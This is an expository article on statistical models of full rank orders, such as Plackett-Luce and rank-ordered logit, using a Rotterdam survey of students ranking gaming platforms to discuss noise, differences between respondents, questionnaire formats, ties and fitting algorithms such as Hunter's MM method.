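# Learning human preferences from rankings: statistical models of full rank orders and what they show about differences between people

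## What a ranking records and what a model adds to it

Preference learning uses people's choices and comparisons to estimate what they want. One common kind of evidence is the full ranking, in which a person (the respondent) orders all the options on a list from most to least preferred. A statistical model of rankings uses many such orders to estimate utilities, numbers that are higher for options people like more. Psychologists developed the first such models in the 1920s to measure things like handwriting quality, and economists later adapted them to study demand for products such as electric cars.

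Developers of AI systems now use the same statistics. People compare several outputs of a language model, and the developers fit a reward model that gives higher scores to the kind people preferred. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, presents this as a replacement for specifying the learning goal by hand.

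### One student's answer

In a survey at Erasmus University Rotterdam, 91 students ranked six gaming platforms. *Miscellaneous models*, a tutorial for the R statistics package mlogit, prints the first student's data. This student was 33, played two hours a week, and owned a PlayStation and a PC. The student's ranking was PlayStation, Xbox, PlayStation Portable (PSP), PC, GameCube, GameBoy, which put the PC behind two platforms the student did not own.

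The order records which option the student ranked higher in each of the 15 pairs that six options make. Asking only for the favourite would have covered five pairs, the PlayStation against each of the others. The order also contains no contradictions, because a student who has to write down a single order cannot produce one, however unsure they are. Fifteen separate questions about pairs would allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns of answers, and only 720 of those correspond to an order of six options. The rest contain loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

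The order does not record how strongly the student prefers one platform to another. The student may find the PlayStation and the Xbox nearly interchangeable and the GameBoy unbearable, or may care only about having a PlayStation and be indifferent to the rest. *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides from New York University, states that choices reveal rankings but not utility. The order also does not show whether the student would give the same ranking again. A week later, the student might swap the PSP and the PC.

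Such an answer can be written in two notations that are easy to confuse. *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data* (Vijfvinkel, 2017), a bachelor's thesis at Rotterdam, sets out both. The platforms are numbered in the order the data file lists them: 1 Xbox, 2 PlayStation, 3 PSP, 4 GameCube, 5 GameBoy, 6 PC. The vector yᵢ gives the rank that person i assigned to each platform, so y₁ = (2, 1, 3, 5, 6, 4). The vector rᵢ gives the platforms in order of rank, so r₁ = (2, 1, 3, 6, 4, 5). The first three entries are the same in both, so a program that confused the vectors would get this student's top three platforms right and the last three wrong.

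### Utility with a random part

To get from orders to distances, a model has to assume something about why answers vary. A random utility model gives person i a utility for option j in two parts:

Uᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢⱼ is the systematic part, which the analyst hopes to estimate, and εᵢⱼ is a random draw. The student ranks the options from the highest total to the lowest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 1.0 for the PlayStation, 0.6 for the Xbox and 0 for the PC. If the random draws are −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the totals are 0.8, 1.1 and 0.1, and the student ranks the Xbox first. If the draws are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, the totals are 1.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and the PlayStation ranks first. Two options switch order more often when their values of V are closer, so the frequency of reversals indicates how far apart those values are, which a single ranking cannot show.

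The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which starts from the observation that one person comparing the same two specimens on different occasions gives different answers. Thurstone modeled the perceived quality of each specimen as fluctuating around a most common value, and called the standard deviation of that fluctuation the specimen's discriminal dispersion. In his basic case, one observer judges each pair many times, and the randomness is within that observer.

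When a survey asks each person only once, ε also includes whatever the analyst failed to measure, such as whether a student has a flatmate with an Xbox. A student whose answer looks random to the analyst may be perfectly sure of it. Thurstone treated the step from one judge to many as an extra assumption. He thought it was probably safe for lifted weights, less certain for handwriting, and acceptable for practical purposes provided that the group "is not split in some curious way".

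### No natural zero, and a unit taken from the noise

Adding 10 to all three utilities in the example leaves every order unchanged, because the ranking depends only on the differences between utilities. Utilities therefore have no natural zero, so analysts pick one option as the reference and set its systematic utility to zero. In the gaming data, that option is usually the PC.

The unit of utility is also arbitrary, because multiplying V and ε by the same positive number changes no order. *Static Discrete Choice Models*, a set of course notes, makes this point for choices in general. An analyst can learn only how large V is relative to ε, so the model has to fix the spread of ε in advance. Most ranking models do this by drawing each ε independently from a standard type-I extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The odds that one option beats another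 then equal e raised to the difference in their systematic utilities. For example, a gap of 0.4 between PlayStation and Xbox gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60 percent.

Thurstone did the equivalent with normal distributions, choosing the origin arbitrarily and using the dispersion as his unit. In his simplest case, the distance between two specimens is 1.4142 times the normal deviate of the proportion who prefer the first. For 60 percent, that deviate is 0.253 and the distance is 0.36, compared with 0.41 in the extreme value model. Both distances describe the same preference, based on the same evidence, but in different units.

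Doubling the systematic gap from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the odds to 2.2 to 1, and halving the noise while the gap stays at 0.4 raises them by the same amount. This makes comparisons between people hard to interpret. If one group of students has larger estimated utilities than another, its members may feel more strongly about gaming platforms, or they may only have answered more carefully.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

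Assuming independent extreme value draws gives the model a strong property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are available. In the invented example, when all three platforms are available, the model gives the PlayStation 49 percent of first places, the Xbox 33 percent and the PC 18 percent. Without the PC, the PlayStation gets 60 percent and the Xbox 40 percent, so the odds between them are still 1.5 to 1.

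This makes rankings easier to model. Once the PlayStation is ranked first, second place is a new choice among the remaining platforms, and the odds between them are unchanged. According to mlogit, a full ranking can then be split into a series of choices of the best option from a shrinking set.

Cases where the property is wrong are also easy to find. If we leave out the PC and add a second PlayStation that differs from the first only in colour, the model gives each PlayStation 37 percent and cuts the Xbox from 40 percent to 25, although nobody who preferred the Xbox has a new reason to switch. The PlayStation and the PSP on the students' list come close to this case, since both are Sony machines and someone drawn to one may well be drawn to the other.

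Differences between people cause a second kind of failure, which Stanford's textbook treats as a key limitation. A group's combined choices can violate the property even when each person's choices obey it. Suppose half the students choose the PlayStation, the Xbox and the PC with probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent, and the other half with probabilities of 10, 10 and 80 percent. Overall, the PlayStation leads the Xbox by 35 percent to 15, or 2.3 to 1. Without the PC, the first half splits 75 to 25 and the second half 50 to 50, so the overall lead shrinks to 62.5 percent against 37.5, or 1.7 to 1, although the ratio within each half stays the same.

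### Where the ranking models came from

Thurstone also applied his law beyond sensations, for example to the relative seriousness of offences, as he recounts in *The Measurement of Value*. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce started instead from an axiom, the constancy of the odds. He showed that, if no option is ever certain to win or to lose, each option has a positive weight and is chosen with probability proportional to that weight. The weight is known in the ranking literature as the option's worth, and the logarithm of the worth is the systematic utility.

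Luce's axiom concerns single choices. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined probabilities over whole orders and applied them to election votes. His general scheme allows up to r! − 1 parameters for r objects, which is 719 for six gaming platforms. The version that became standard gives each option one worth, so six platforms need only five free parameters. Each place in the order is filled from the remaining options, with probability proportional to worth. The documentation of PlackettLuce, another R package, traces the name Plackett-Luce model to this 1975 paper.

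Economists extended the Plackett-Luce model by letting utilities depend on covariates, which are measured characteristics of a person or an option, such as age or ownership. Vijfvinkel credits this version, the rank-ordered logit, to Beggs, Cardell and Hausman, who introduced it in a 1981 article on the potential demand for electric cars.

### How people can differ

Suppose 60 percent of a large group rank the PlayStation above the Xbox. It may be that 60 percent firmly prefer the PlayStation and the other 40 percent firmly prefer the Xbox. This is taste heterogeneity, meaning that the systematic utilities themselves differ from person to person. Or everyone may share the same slight preference for the PlayStation, a utility gap of 0.4, and random noise leads 40 percent to rank the Xbox higher. Or a fifth of the group may know the consoles and all prefer the PlayStation, while the other four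 fifths order them at random and split evenly.

A second round of answers would distinguish the three explanations. If tastes are firm, everyone repeats their first answer. If everyone shares a slight preference and draws fresh noise each time, only 52 percent repeat it. In the group where most people guess, 60 percent repeat it. Many surveys, including the gaming survey, have only one ranking per person, so the analyst has to rely on the model's assumed form to tell the explanations apart.

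The amount of noise can also differ between people. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, let it vary between people and within one person's series of answers, and they list fatigue among their keywords. Two students who agree entirely on how good the platforms are can still give very different answers because one is tired or in a hurry.

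Most people can name a favourite from a long list, but fewer can say which of two consoles they have never used should come fifth. Ranking ability is the number of places, from the top, that a respondent fills by preference before ordering the rest at random. A student with a ranking ability of two who ranks six options fills the first two places by preference and puts the other four in one of 24 equally likely orders. Milanović (2017), in *Customers’ ranking inabilities in optimizing customer journeys*, mentions that respondents may instead copy the remaining options in the order printed on the questionnaire. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, warn that an analysis of the complete rankings may be substantially biased if some respondents cannot rank all the options.

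The three kinds of difference are hard to tell apart in data. When Vijfvinkel simulated respondents who could all rank perfectly but had different tastes, a model built to detect ranking ability classed many of them as unable to rank anything.

### The gaming data

Fok and colleagues were the first to analyse the Rotterdam survey, and they did so to study ranking ability. Van Dijk, Fok and Paap (2007) had already proposed the model in a working paper of the same title. The students also reported their gender and rated the importance of several platform features on a five-point scale. The public copy documented in mlogit's *Ranked data for gaming platforms* has only the ranks, the ownership of each platform, age and weekly gaming hours. According to Milanović, a quarter of the students were women, and the students averaged 3.9 hours of gaming a week.

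The table combines the ownership shares that Milanović reports with Vijfvinkel's counts of how many students put each platform in each place. The counts for each platform add up to 90 because Vijfvinkel dropped one student who had given two platforms the same rank; the mlogit tutorial keeps all 91. The average ranks are calculated from the counts.

| Platform | Owned by | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Average rank |
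|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 87.9% | 39 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 2.60 |
| Xbox | 13.2% | 18 | 26 | 25 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 2.69 |
| PlayStation | 31.9% | 17 | 27 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 2.88 |
| PSP | 9.9% | 7 | 9 | 18 | 28 | 16 | 12 | 3.81 |
| GameCube | 8.8% | 7 | 9 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 30 | 4.34 |
| GameBoy | 13.2% | 2 | 6 | 8 | 15 | 31 | 28 | 4.68 |

More than twice as many students ranked the PC first as ranked the Xbox first, but the two have almost the same average rank because 11 students put the PC last and only two put the Xbox last. Those 11 may dislike playing on a PC, which would be a difference in taste. Some of them may also have stopped thinking about their answers around third place.

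## Deciding what to ask: full rankings, top choices or partial orders

If the Rotterdam survey had asked only for each student's favourite platform, it would not have shown that 11 students ranked the PC last. Survey designers must decide how much of the order to ask for. A longer answer gives the analyst more information but takes more effort, and people may stop trying before they reach the end.

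The easiest question asks only for the top choice, which is a single decision. A top-few question asks for the best two or three options, either in order or as an unordered set. A best-worst question asks for the favourite and the least favourite and leaves the others unranked. For long lists, researchers usually repeat the best-worst question over small subsets until every option has appeared several times. A full ranking of six platforms takes five decisions, since the last place follows automatically. Asking about every pair takes 15 decisions for six options and 45 for ten. Each comparison is easy, but there are many of them and the answers can contradict each other.

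### How much more a full ranking contains

Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate a parameter from a set of answers. Standard errors are inversely proportional to its square root, so quadrupling the information halves them.

Suppose that people like six options equally and answer according to the Plackett-Luce model. They choose first from six options, then from the remaining five, and so on down to two. In a choice from m equally liked options, each has probability 1/m, and the information about the utilities is proportional to m × (1/m) × (1 − 1/m), which is 1 − 1/m. Every option is equally likely to survive to each stage, so the information from the five stages adds up:

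5/6 + 4/5 + 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 3.55

The top choice alone supplies the first term, 5/6. In this idealised case, a full ranking carries 3.55 ÷ 0.833 = 4.26 times as much information, so for the same number of responses, full rankings give standard errors that are smaller by a factor of √4.26, or about 2.06.

The same reasoning gives figures for the other formats, all for six equally liked options and relative to the top choice.

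| Question | Decisions | Information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top three, unordered | 3 | 2.74 | 0.60 |
| Top three, in order | 3 | 2.86 | 0.59 |
| Best and worst | 2 | 3.47 | 0.54 |
| Full ranking | 5 | 4.26 | 0.48 |
| All 15 pairs, fresh noise each time | 15 | 9.00 | 0.33 |

Asking people to order their top three options adds surprisingly little information to asking which three they are. Asking for the best and worst options seems to yield a lot of information for little effort, but this depends on the shape of the noise distribution. Extreme value noise has a long right tail, so a mediocre option often comes first because of one high draw, whereas an option seldom comes last unless people like it less. The worst choice is therefore more informative than the best, though the reverse would be true if the long tail were on the left.

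The model can therefore give different results depending on whether the analyst works from best to worst or from worst to best. The manual for Stata's *rologit*, a command for fitting rank-ordered logits, shows this with employers' rankings of job applicants. Good grades have a coefficient of 2.00 when the analyst works from best to worst. When the analyst reverses the rankings to model unattractiveness, the coefficient is −1.10, rather than the −2.00 that a symmetric model would give. A questionnaire that tells people to pick the best option first, then the next best, at least matches the order in which the model assigns ranks.

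The figure for pairs assumes that the student's random part is drawn afresh for each of the 15 questions. If it stays the same because it reflects a lasting influence, such as a flatmate's Xbox, the 15 answers only give the student's ranking and carry 4.26 times as much information as a top choice. Splitting an existing ranking into 15 pairs adds no information either.

### The gain in the gaming data

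When Milanović fitted the gaming data, the standard error of the ownership effect (how much owning a platform raises its utility) was 0.39 with top choices alone and 0.19 with full rankings. The ratio of 2.05 is almost exactly what the calculation predicts, although the close match is partly luck because the students did not like the six platforms equally.

The gain was much larger for unpopular platforms. The standard error of the GameBoy's baseline utility relative to the PC fell from 0.92 with top choices to 0.29 with full rankings, while the PlayStation's fell from 0.46 to 0.27. Only two students ranked the GameBoy first, so top choices alone provided very little evidence about how much the other students disliked it.

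The estimate of the ownership effect also changed, from 1.78 to 0.96. The two estimates should have been close if the students had filled every place by the same preferences and with the same amount of noise. In a similar example in Stata's manual, personnel managers produced eight rankings of applicants for research jobs. The standard error for work experience fell from 1.10 to 0.29, but the estimate also fell, from 2.55 to 1.39. With eight rankings, the change in the estimate could easily be due to chance.

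The gain from a full ranking is real only if the lower places reflect preference. If a student orders the last four platforms at random, the software still treats the ranking as five choices. It reports a smaller standard error, but the random choices have pulled the estimate towards zero. Milder carelessness also loses information, because information falls with the square of consistency, which is the size of the systematic utilities relative to the noise. If consistency halves after first place, the lower places carry a quarter of the information they otherwise would. The advantage of a full ranking then drops from 4.26 to 1.82, even if the analyst knows about the change and allows for it. Analysts can test for a drop in consistency before they rely on the lower places.

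### Experiments that compared formats

Changing the question can also change the preferences people appear to have. Yoo and Doiron (2013), in *The use of alternative preference elicitation methods in complex discrete choice experiments*, analysed two kinds of best-worst question about nursing jobs. In one, respondents chose the best and worst of several jobs; in the other, they chose the best and worst features of a single job. Pay mattered more, relative to other features, when people compared whole jobs. Yoo and Doiron found little evidence for the obvious explanation, that people fall back on salary because several jobs are too much to take in at once.

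*A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice* (Whitty, Walker and colleagues, 2014) asked 24 adults to talk through both kinds of task on health-care priorities. When participants chose between whole options, they clearly traded off several features against each other. A sample of 24 can show how people reason but is too small to establish how common each way of reasoning is.

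In *Two for the price of one*, Huls, Lancsar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 2,935 Australian taxpayers to three formats, one of which was full ranking. Each person saw 16 sets of three options: two policies against obesity and the status quo. One group picked the best and then the worst, a second picked the best and then the second best, and a third ranked the options from one to three. With only three options, every format yields a full order, so the researchers could fit the same model to all of them.

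Ranking was the most comfortable format. Among people asked to rank, 69 percent called the task easy, compared with 59 percent of those asked to pick the worst and 49 percent of those asked to pick the second best. People in the ranking group were also the least likely to say they would have preferred another format.

The second answers were less useful than the theory suggests. On a scale where first choices in the best-worst group have a consistency of 1, that group's worst choices scored 0.39, so they carried about 15 percent of the information they would have if they were as consistent as the first choices. This removes most of the advantage shown in the table. In the ranking group, consistency fell much less, from 0.69 for first places to 0.61 for second places. The two answers also implied different preferences. Based on first choices, people would pay between $5.44 and $5.77 a year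 in extra tax for each percentage-point cut in the obesity rate, compared with between $6.40 and $7.71 based on second choices. In all three groups, statistical tests rejected the assumption that first and second choices expressed the same preferences, even after allowing for different amounts of noise.

For three equally liked options, a full order should reduce standard errors by a factor of 1.32. When Huls and colleagues pooled the first and second choices, the standard error of the dollar figure fell only in the group that picked the best and second best, from 0.59 to 0.49. It rose from 0.48 to 0.51 with ranking and from 0.47 to 0.69 with best-worst. Their models let tastes vary between people, so the factor of 1.32 is only a rough benchmark. Still, these results don't fit well with their abstract, which concludes that all three formats are more efficient than first choices alone. Their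 practical advice is more cautious. They recommend asking only for the favourite unless the budget or the population is small, and then using ranking or repeated best choices.

Best-worst questions did much better in Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*. One sample of 101 people ranked ten life values, such as benevolence, hedonism and power, then ranked them again minutes later. Another sample of 100 twice completed a best-worst task on the same values, picking the most and least important from each of 11 subsets of five or six. The researchers scored each value by how often a person picked it as most important minus how often they picked it as least important.

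Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was used to compare each person's two orders. Average agreement was 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best-worst. Some participants saw the values under different labels the second time. When the labels stayed the same, the averages were 0.55 and 0.82. A tau of 0.55 means that a person put about 78 percent of the 45 pairs in the same order both times. The middle of the ranking changed most. Sixth place went to a different value the second time in 81 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for first place and 62 percent for last place.

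The advantage of the best-worst task comes partly from asking more questions. A best-worst respondent made 22 selections per round and took 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 for those who ranked. Averaging several rankings from the same person would also have made the ranking results more stable. The display may have contributed too, because Liang and colleagues shuffled the list for the ranking task but kept the order within each best-worst subset fixed. Someone who tended to click near the top would therefore have repeated their best-worst answers but changed their rankings.

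A third sample of 148 people did both tasks, and the two orders agreed at 0.75 when the labels matched. The two formats therefore seem to measure largely the same preferences, at least for values people have held for years.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Ranking three policies is easy because choosing the best and worst fixes the whole order, while ranking ten abstract values leaves eight in the middle to sort. Huls and colleagues also took one worst choice from each set of three, whereas Liang and colleagues combined 11 from each person. Ranking looks like the better choice for very short lists. For lists of ten or more, the evidence favors repeated best-worst questions, if respondents have time for them. Neither experiment settles which method is better for lists of intermediate length, such as the six gaming platforms.

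### How ties and unranked options enter the likelihood

Fitting the model means finding the utilities that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the answers people gave. A respondent who gives a strict full ranking contributes the probability of that one order, while a respondent who gives a partial answer contributes the total probability of all the orders that fit it.

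With the invented utilities from before (1.0 for the PlayStation, 0.6 for the Xbox and 0 for the PC), the order PlayStation, Xbox, PC has a probability of 32 percent, and Xbox, PlayStation, PC has 24 percent. A student who ties the two consoles above the PC contributes the sum, 56 percent, to the likelihood. This treats the tie as a strict preference that the student did not reveal. A tie more naturally means that the student finds the consoles about equally good. According to Stata, a model with a minimum noticeable difference might suit ties better but would need more computation.

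A student who lists only the PlayStation contributes a factor of 0.49 to the likelihood, which is the probability that the PlayStation comes first. The Xbox and the PC still count as options the student passed over, with no assumption about their order. Recording them as tied for last gives the same factor, because the probabilities of all possible orders of the remaining options sum to one.

If a student answers "cannot say" about an item, the analyst should remove it from that student's list rather than code it as unranked. Suppose a student prefers the PlayStation to the Xbox and has never played on a PC. If the PC is coded as unranked, the software places it below both consoles, which records a dislike the student never expressed. The student's contribution to the likelihood is then 32 percent, compared with 60 percent if the PC is removed. Removing it assumes the independence of irrelevant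 alternatives, and can mislead if students are unfamiliar with a platform because it does not appeal to them.

Unordered answers fit the same scheme. Albagli (2026), in *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings*, proves that existing routines for ties can analyse a set of favourites with no order among them, such as a respondent's top three. The analyst codes the chosen options as tied for first place and the rest as tied for second. This is algebraically the same as the multichoice logit, a specialised model that van Ophem and colleagues published in 1999 and that few researchers have used since. Stata's manual for version 15 lists such data among those *rologit* cannot analyse, along with answers that give only a best and a worst option. Best-worst answers can also be coded with ties, by treating the middle options as tied. That coding assumes that the worst option is the last place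 in the same order, which the worst choices in the obesity experiment give reason to doubt.

Vijfvinkel dropped the one gaming student who gave a tie, which can hardly change the results. But in a survey with many ties, dropping everyone who gave one would remove the people who see the least difference between the options, and the remaining rankings would make the options look further apart than they are.

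### Choices for the questionnaire

With six options, asking for the top three in order captures about two thirds of the information in a full ranking, and people do not have to fill in the positions they are least sure of. It is a sensible default when many respondents will not know every option. However, it reveals little about the unpopular options, so an analyst who needs to know what people dislike also has to ask which options they would rank lowest.

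Longer lists need to be split into smaller sets. Best-worst tasks usually show four or five items at a time, according to *Placing the values and preferences of people most affected by TB*, an article on tuberculosis screening. In a survey of 750 people, Bir, Delgado and Widmar (2022) shortened the task further by first using filter questions to find out which attributes mattered to each respondent.

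Each respondent should see the options in a new random order, and the survey should store that order. If a fifth of respondents copy the list as printed and the Xbox is always at the top, its share of first places includes 20 percentage points from people who expressed no preference. With random orders, each of the six platforms gets about 3.3 of those points. The copied answers still make the platforms look more equally popular than they are, but they no longer favour one platform, and the analyst can use the stored orders to look for copying.

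Allowing ties and "cannot say" prevents people from inventing preferences, and the likelihood can accommodate both. However, some respondents may use these options to finish sooner. One way to check for this is to give a random part of the sample a version that allows neither, then compare the ranking positions that both groups filled.

It is also worth asking some respondents to rank the same options again, in a new random order and preferably days later, when they are less likely to remember their first answer. Comparing the two rankings shows which positions are stable and helps separate noise from differences in taste.

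## Writing down the ranking model and fitting it

To estimate utilities from a set of orders, an analyst needs a formula for the probability of each order. In the Plackett-Luce model, each place, starting with first, goes to one of the remaining options with probability proportional to its worth. If options A, B and C have worths 6, 3 and 1, A comes first with probability 6/10. B then comes second with probability 3/4, which leaves C last. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

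With J options, the probability of a ranking r is a product of J − 1 such factors:

P(r) = ∏ⱼ w(rⱼ) / Sⱼ, for j = 1 to J − 1

Here w(rⱼ) is the worth of the option in place j, and Sⱼ is the total worth of the options still available for that place.

The formula rests on two assumptions, both stated in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023). The first is Luce's choice axiom. The second is that a person fills each place by choosing the best of what is left, independently of earlier choices. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen call Luce's version of this second assumption his Ranking Postulate in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*. A student who wants one console and one computer would violate the second assumption. After putting the PlayStation first, the student would move the PC ahead of the Xbox because a second console would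 add little.

If both assumptions hold, the probability that A ranks above B is the same whether or not C is on the list. With C on the list, A ranks above B in the orders ABC, ACB and CAB, whose probabilities are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.067. These add up to 2/3, which is also the probability that A beats B without C. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) proves this consistency for lists of any length. Analysts can therefore combine rankings of different subsets of the options in one model.

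### Why extreme value noise gives the same formula

The random utility model, U = V + ε, gives exactly the same product if the random draws ε are independent and follow the type-I extreme value (Gumbel) distribution. Under this distribution, the probability that ε is below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ).

This is easiest to see by treating the ranking as a race in which each option has a finishing time T = e⁻ᵁ. The option with the highest utility finishes first, the next highest second, and so on. The probability that an option has not finished by time t is the probability that U is below −ln t, which is exp(−wt), with w = eⱽ. Each finishing time therefore follows an exponential distribution with rate w, the option's worth.

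Exponential finishing times are memoryless, which means that an option still running has the same chance of finishing in the next instant however long the race has lasted. That chance is proportional to the option's worth. If A, B and C have worths of 6, 3 and 1, A finishes first with probability 6/10. B and C are then in the same position as at the start, so B beats C with probability 3/4. These two probabilities are the factors in the Plackett-Luce formula for the ranking A, B, C. The argument fails with normally distributed noise, because the odds between B and C for second place then depend on which option came first.

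### Ranking from the top or from the bottom

Now suppose that people rank from the bottom, eliminating the worst option and then the worst of the rest. At each step, the probability of eliminating an option is proportional to the reciprocal of the same worth as before: 1/6 for A, 1/3 for B and 1 for C. C is eliminated first with probability 1/1.5, or 2/3. B is then eliminated before A with probability 2/3 as well, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.444 instead of 0.45. The other orders change proportionally more.

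| Order | Choosing the best first | Eliminating the worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45.0% | 44.4% |
| A, C, B | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 25.7% | 22.2% |
| B, C, A | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| C, A, B | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| C, B, A | 3.3% | 2.8% |

Comparing two options at a time cannot reveal the difference between the columns, because in both of them, A ranks above B with probability 2/3, A above C with probability 6/7 and B above C with probability 3/4.

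The two procedures give different odds of A ranking above B among people who put C last. If people eliminate from the bottom, C is already gone when they compare A with B, so the odds are w_A to w_B, or 2 to 1. If they choose from the top, the odds are 45.0 to 25.7, or 1.75 to 1. The general formula for choosing from the top is (w_A + w_C) to (w_B + w_C), which equals w_A to w_B only when A and B have the same worth. The same argument applies to every pair, so the two procedures give identical probabilities only if people like all the options equally.

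Luce published this result in 1959. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) restates it for the whole family of Plackett-Luce models, saying that with three or more options, reversing the rankings gives a different family of models. Yellott discusses a related impossibility theorem about ranking in both directions and credits it to Block and colleagues (1960).

An analyst can fit the data in both directions and compare the results. For the job applicants discussed earlier, Stata reports an Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit where lower is better, of 96.8 for the original direction and 99.7 for the reversed one. This slightly favours ranking from the top, but the comparison uses only eight rankings. The manual has no general advice on which direction is right.

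### The likelihood

The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of everyone's rankings:

ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ln w(rᵢⱼ) − ln Sᵢⱼ]

Here rᵢⱼ is the option that person i put in place j, Sᵢⱼ is the total worth of the options still available to that person, and j again runs from 1 to J − 1. Adding across people assumes that they answered independently.

Utilities have no natural zero, so the worths need a fixed scale. One way to set it is to give a reference option a utility of zero, and therefore a worth of one. Hunter instead makes the worths sum to one, so that each worth is the probability that its option comes first in a full ranking. Both methods give the same fitted probabilities.

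Hunter also shows that ℓ is concave when written in utilities, so an algorithm that keeps increasing ℓ cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. Whether ℓ has a maximum at all depends on the data.

### Fitting with ordinary logit software

The probability of a ranking is a product of choice probabilities, so software for single choices can fit the ranking model once the analyst has reshaped the data. The first gaming student's ranking becomes six rows for the first choice, with the PlayStation marked as chosen, then five rows with the Xbox marked, and so on down to two rows in which the GameCube is chosen over the GameBoy. Each student contributes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 20 rows and five choices, so the 91 students give 455 choices in 1,820 rows. The mlogit program reaches the maximum in five steps of Newton's method, which computes each step from the slope and curvature of ℓ.

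Stata's command instead passes the rankings to a Cox regression, a method for analysing survival times. Allison and Christakis pointed out in 1994 that the two models are equivalent. In the race, a more attractive option has a higher rate of finishing, just as a sicker patient has a higher rate of dying. Each respondent forms a separate stratum, so options race only against others on the same person's list.

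The reshaped file can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The model treats one student's five choices as independent, but if students differ in taste, those choices resemble each other in ways the model leaves out, and the usual standard errors may be too small. Robust standard errors should therefore group the rows by student. Stata's robust option does this automatically, but an analyst who has built the 455 choices by hand has to keep a student identifier.

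### Hunter's algorithm

The term that makes ℓ hard to maximise is −ln S, because S mixes the worths of several options. Hunter replaces it with something simpler, using the inequality

−ln x ≥ 1 − ln y − x/y

which holds for all positive x and y, with equality when x = y. Let x be the total worth S and y its value at the current estimates. The right-hand side is then a straight line in S that touches the curve at the current estimates and lies below it everywhere else. Replacing every −ln S in this way gives a surrogate function that never exceeds ℓ and equals it at the current estimates, so any worths that raise the surrogate must also raise ℓ. In the surrogate each worth appears in its own separate term, which simple algebra can maximise. This alternation between building a lower bound and maximising it is called minorisation-maximisation, or MM.

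The resulting procedure is short:

1. Start with any positive worths, such as equal ones.
2. For each option, go through every choice in which it was available and add up its current worth divided by the total worth available. This gives the number of times people should have picked it if the current worths were right.
3. Multiply the option's worth by the number of times people actually picked it, divided by that expected number.
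4. Rescale the worths to sum to one, and repeat until they stop changing.

Picking an option here means ranking it anywhere but last. Suppose 420 people rank A, B and C, and the six orders occur exactly as often as worths of 6, 3 and 1 predict: 189 ABC, 63 ACB, 108 BAC, 18 BCA, 28 CAB and 14 CBA. They pick A 388 times, B 329 times and C 123 times.

We start with a worth of 1/3 for each. A was available in all 420 first choices, with an expected share of a third, and in the 168 second choices of people who had not put it first, with an expected share of a half. We therefore expect it to be chosen 140 + 84 = 224 times. It was chosen 388 times, so we multiply its worth by 388/224 = 1.73. For B the expected number is 287 and the factor is 1.15, and for C they are 329 and 0.37. The worths after each round of rescaling are as follows.

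| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 53.3% | 35.2% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 32.1% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 59.0% | 30.8% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 59.6% | 30.3% | 10.1% |

The estimates are approaching 60, 30 and 10 percent. They get close quickly and then slow down, which Hunter describes as typical of MM algorithms. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) finds that MM algorithms converge at essentially the same rate as gradient descent, the basic method of repeatedly stepping uphill.

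Hunter tested the algorithm on the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, treating each race as a ranking of the drivers who took part. With 83 drivers, MM needed 26 rounds and about 0.22 million arithmetic operations. Newton's method was unreliable on its own because a step can overshoot and lower the likelihood, even though the likelihood is concave. Hunter replaced each step that did this with an MM step. The combined method took only ten rounds but 14.45 million operations, since each round involves inverting an 82 × 82 matrix. For six gaming platforms the matrix is tiny, so Newton's method is the natural choice.

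The speed of fitting can depend more on how well a method is implemented than on the method itself. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, timed several packages on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Their own package took 1.4 seconds with an algorithm equivalent to MM, while StatRank, which also uses MM, took 23 seconds. A package based on Cox regression took 11 seconds. Published speed tests also conflict. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) found MM slower than a rival spectral method, but the experiments in *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) contradict this result. That paper also proves that Hunter's algorithm is algebraically the same as Sinkhorn's, which rescales the rows and columns of a matrix in turn until their sums match given totals.

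### When the estimate exists

If everyone ranks A first, the data put no upper limit on A's worth. The factor for first place, w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C), keeps rising towards one as w_A grows but never reaches it, so the likelihood has no maximum and the estimated utility of A is infinite. Software that does not check for this may report a large estimate that depends on its stopping rule, with an enormous standard error. Similarly, an option that everyone ranks last has an estimated utility of minus infinity.

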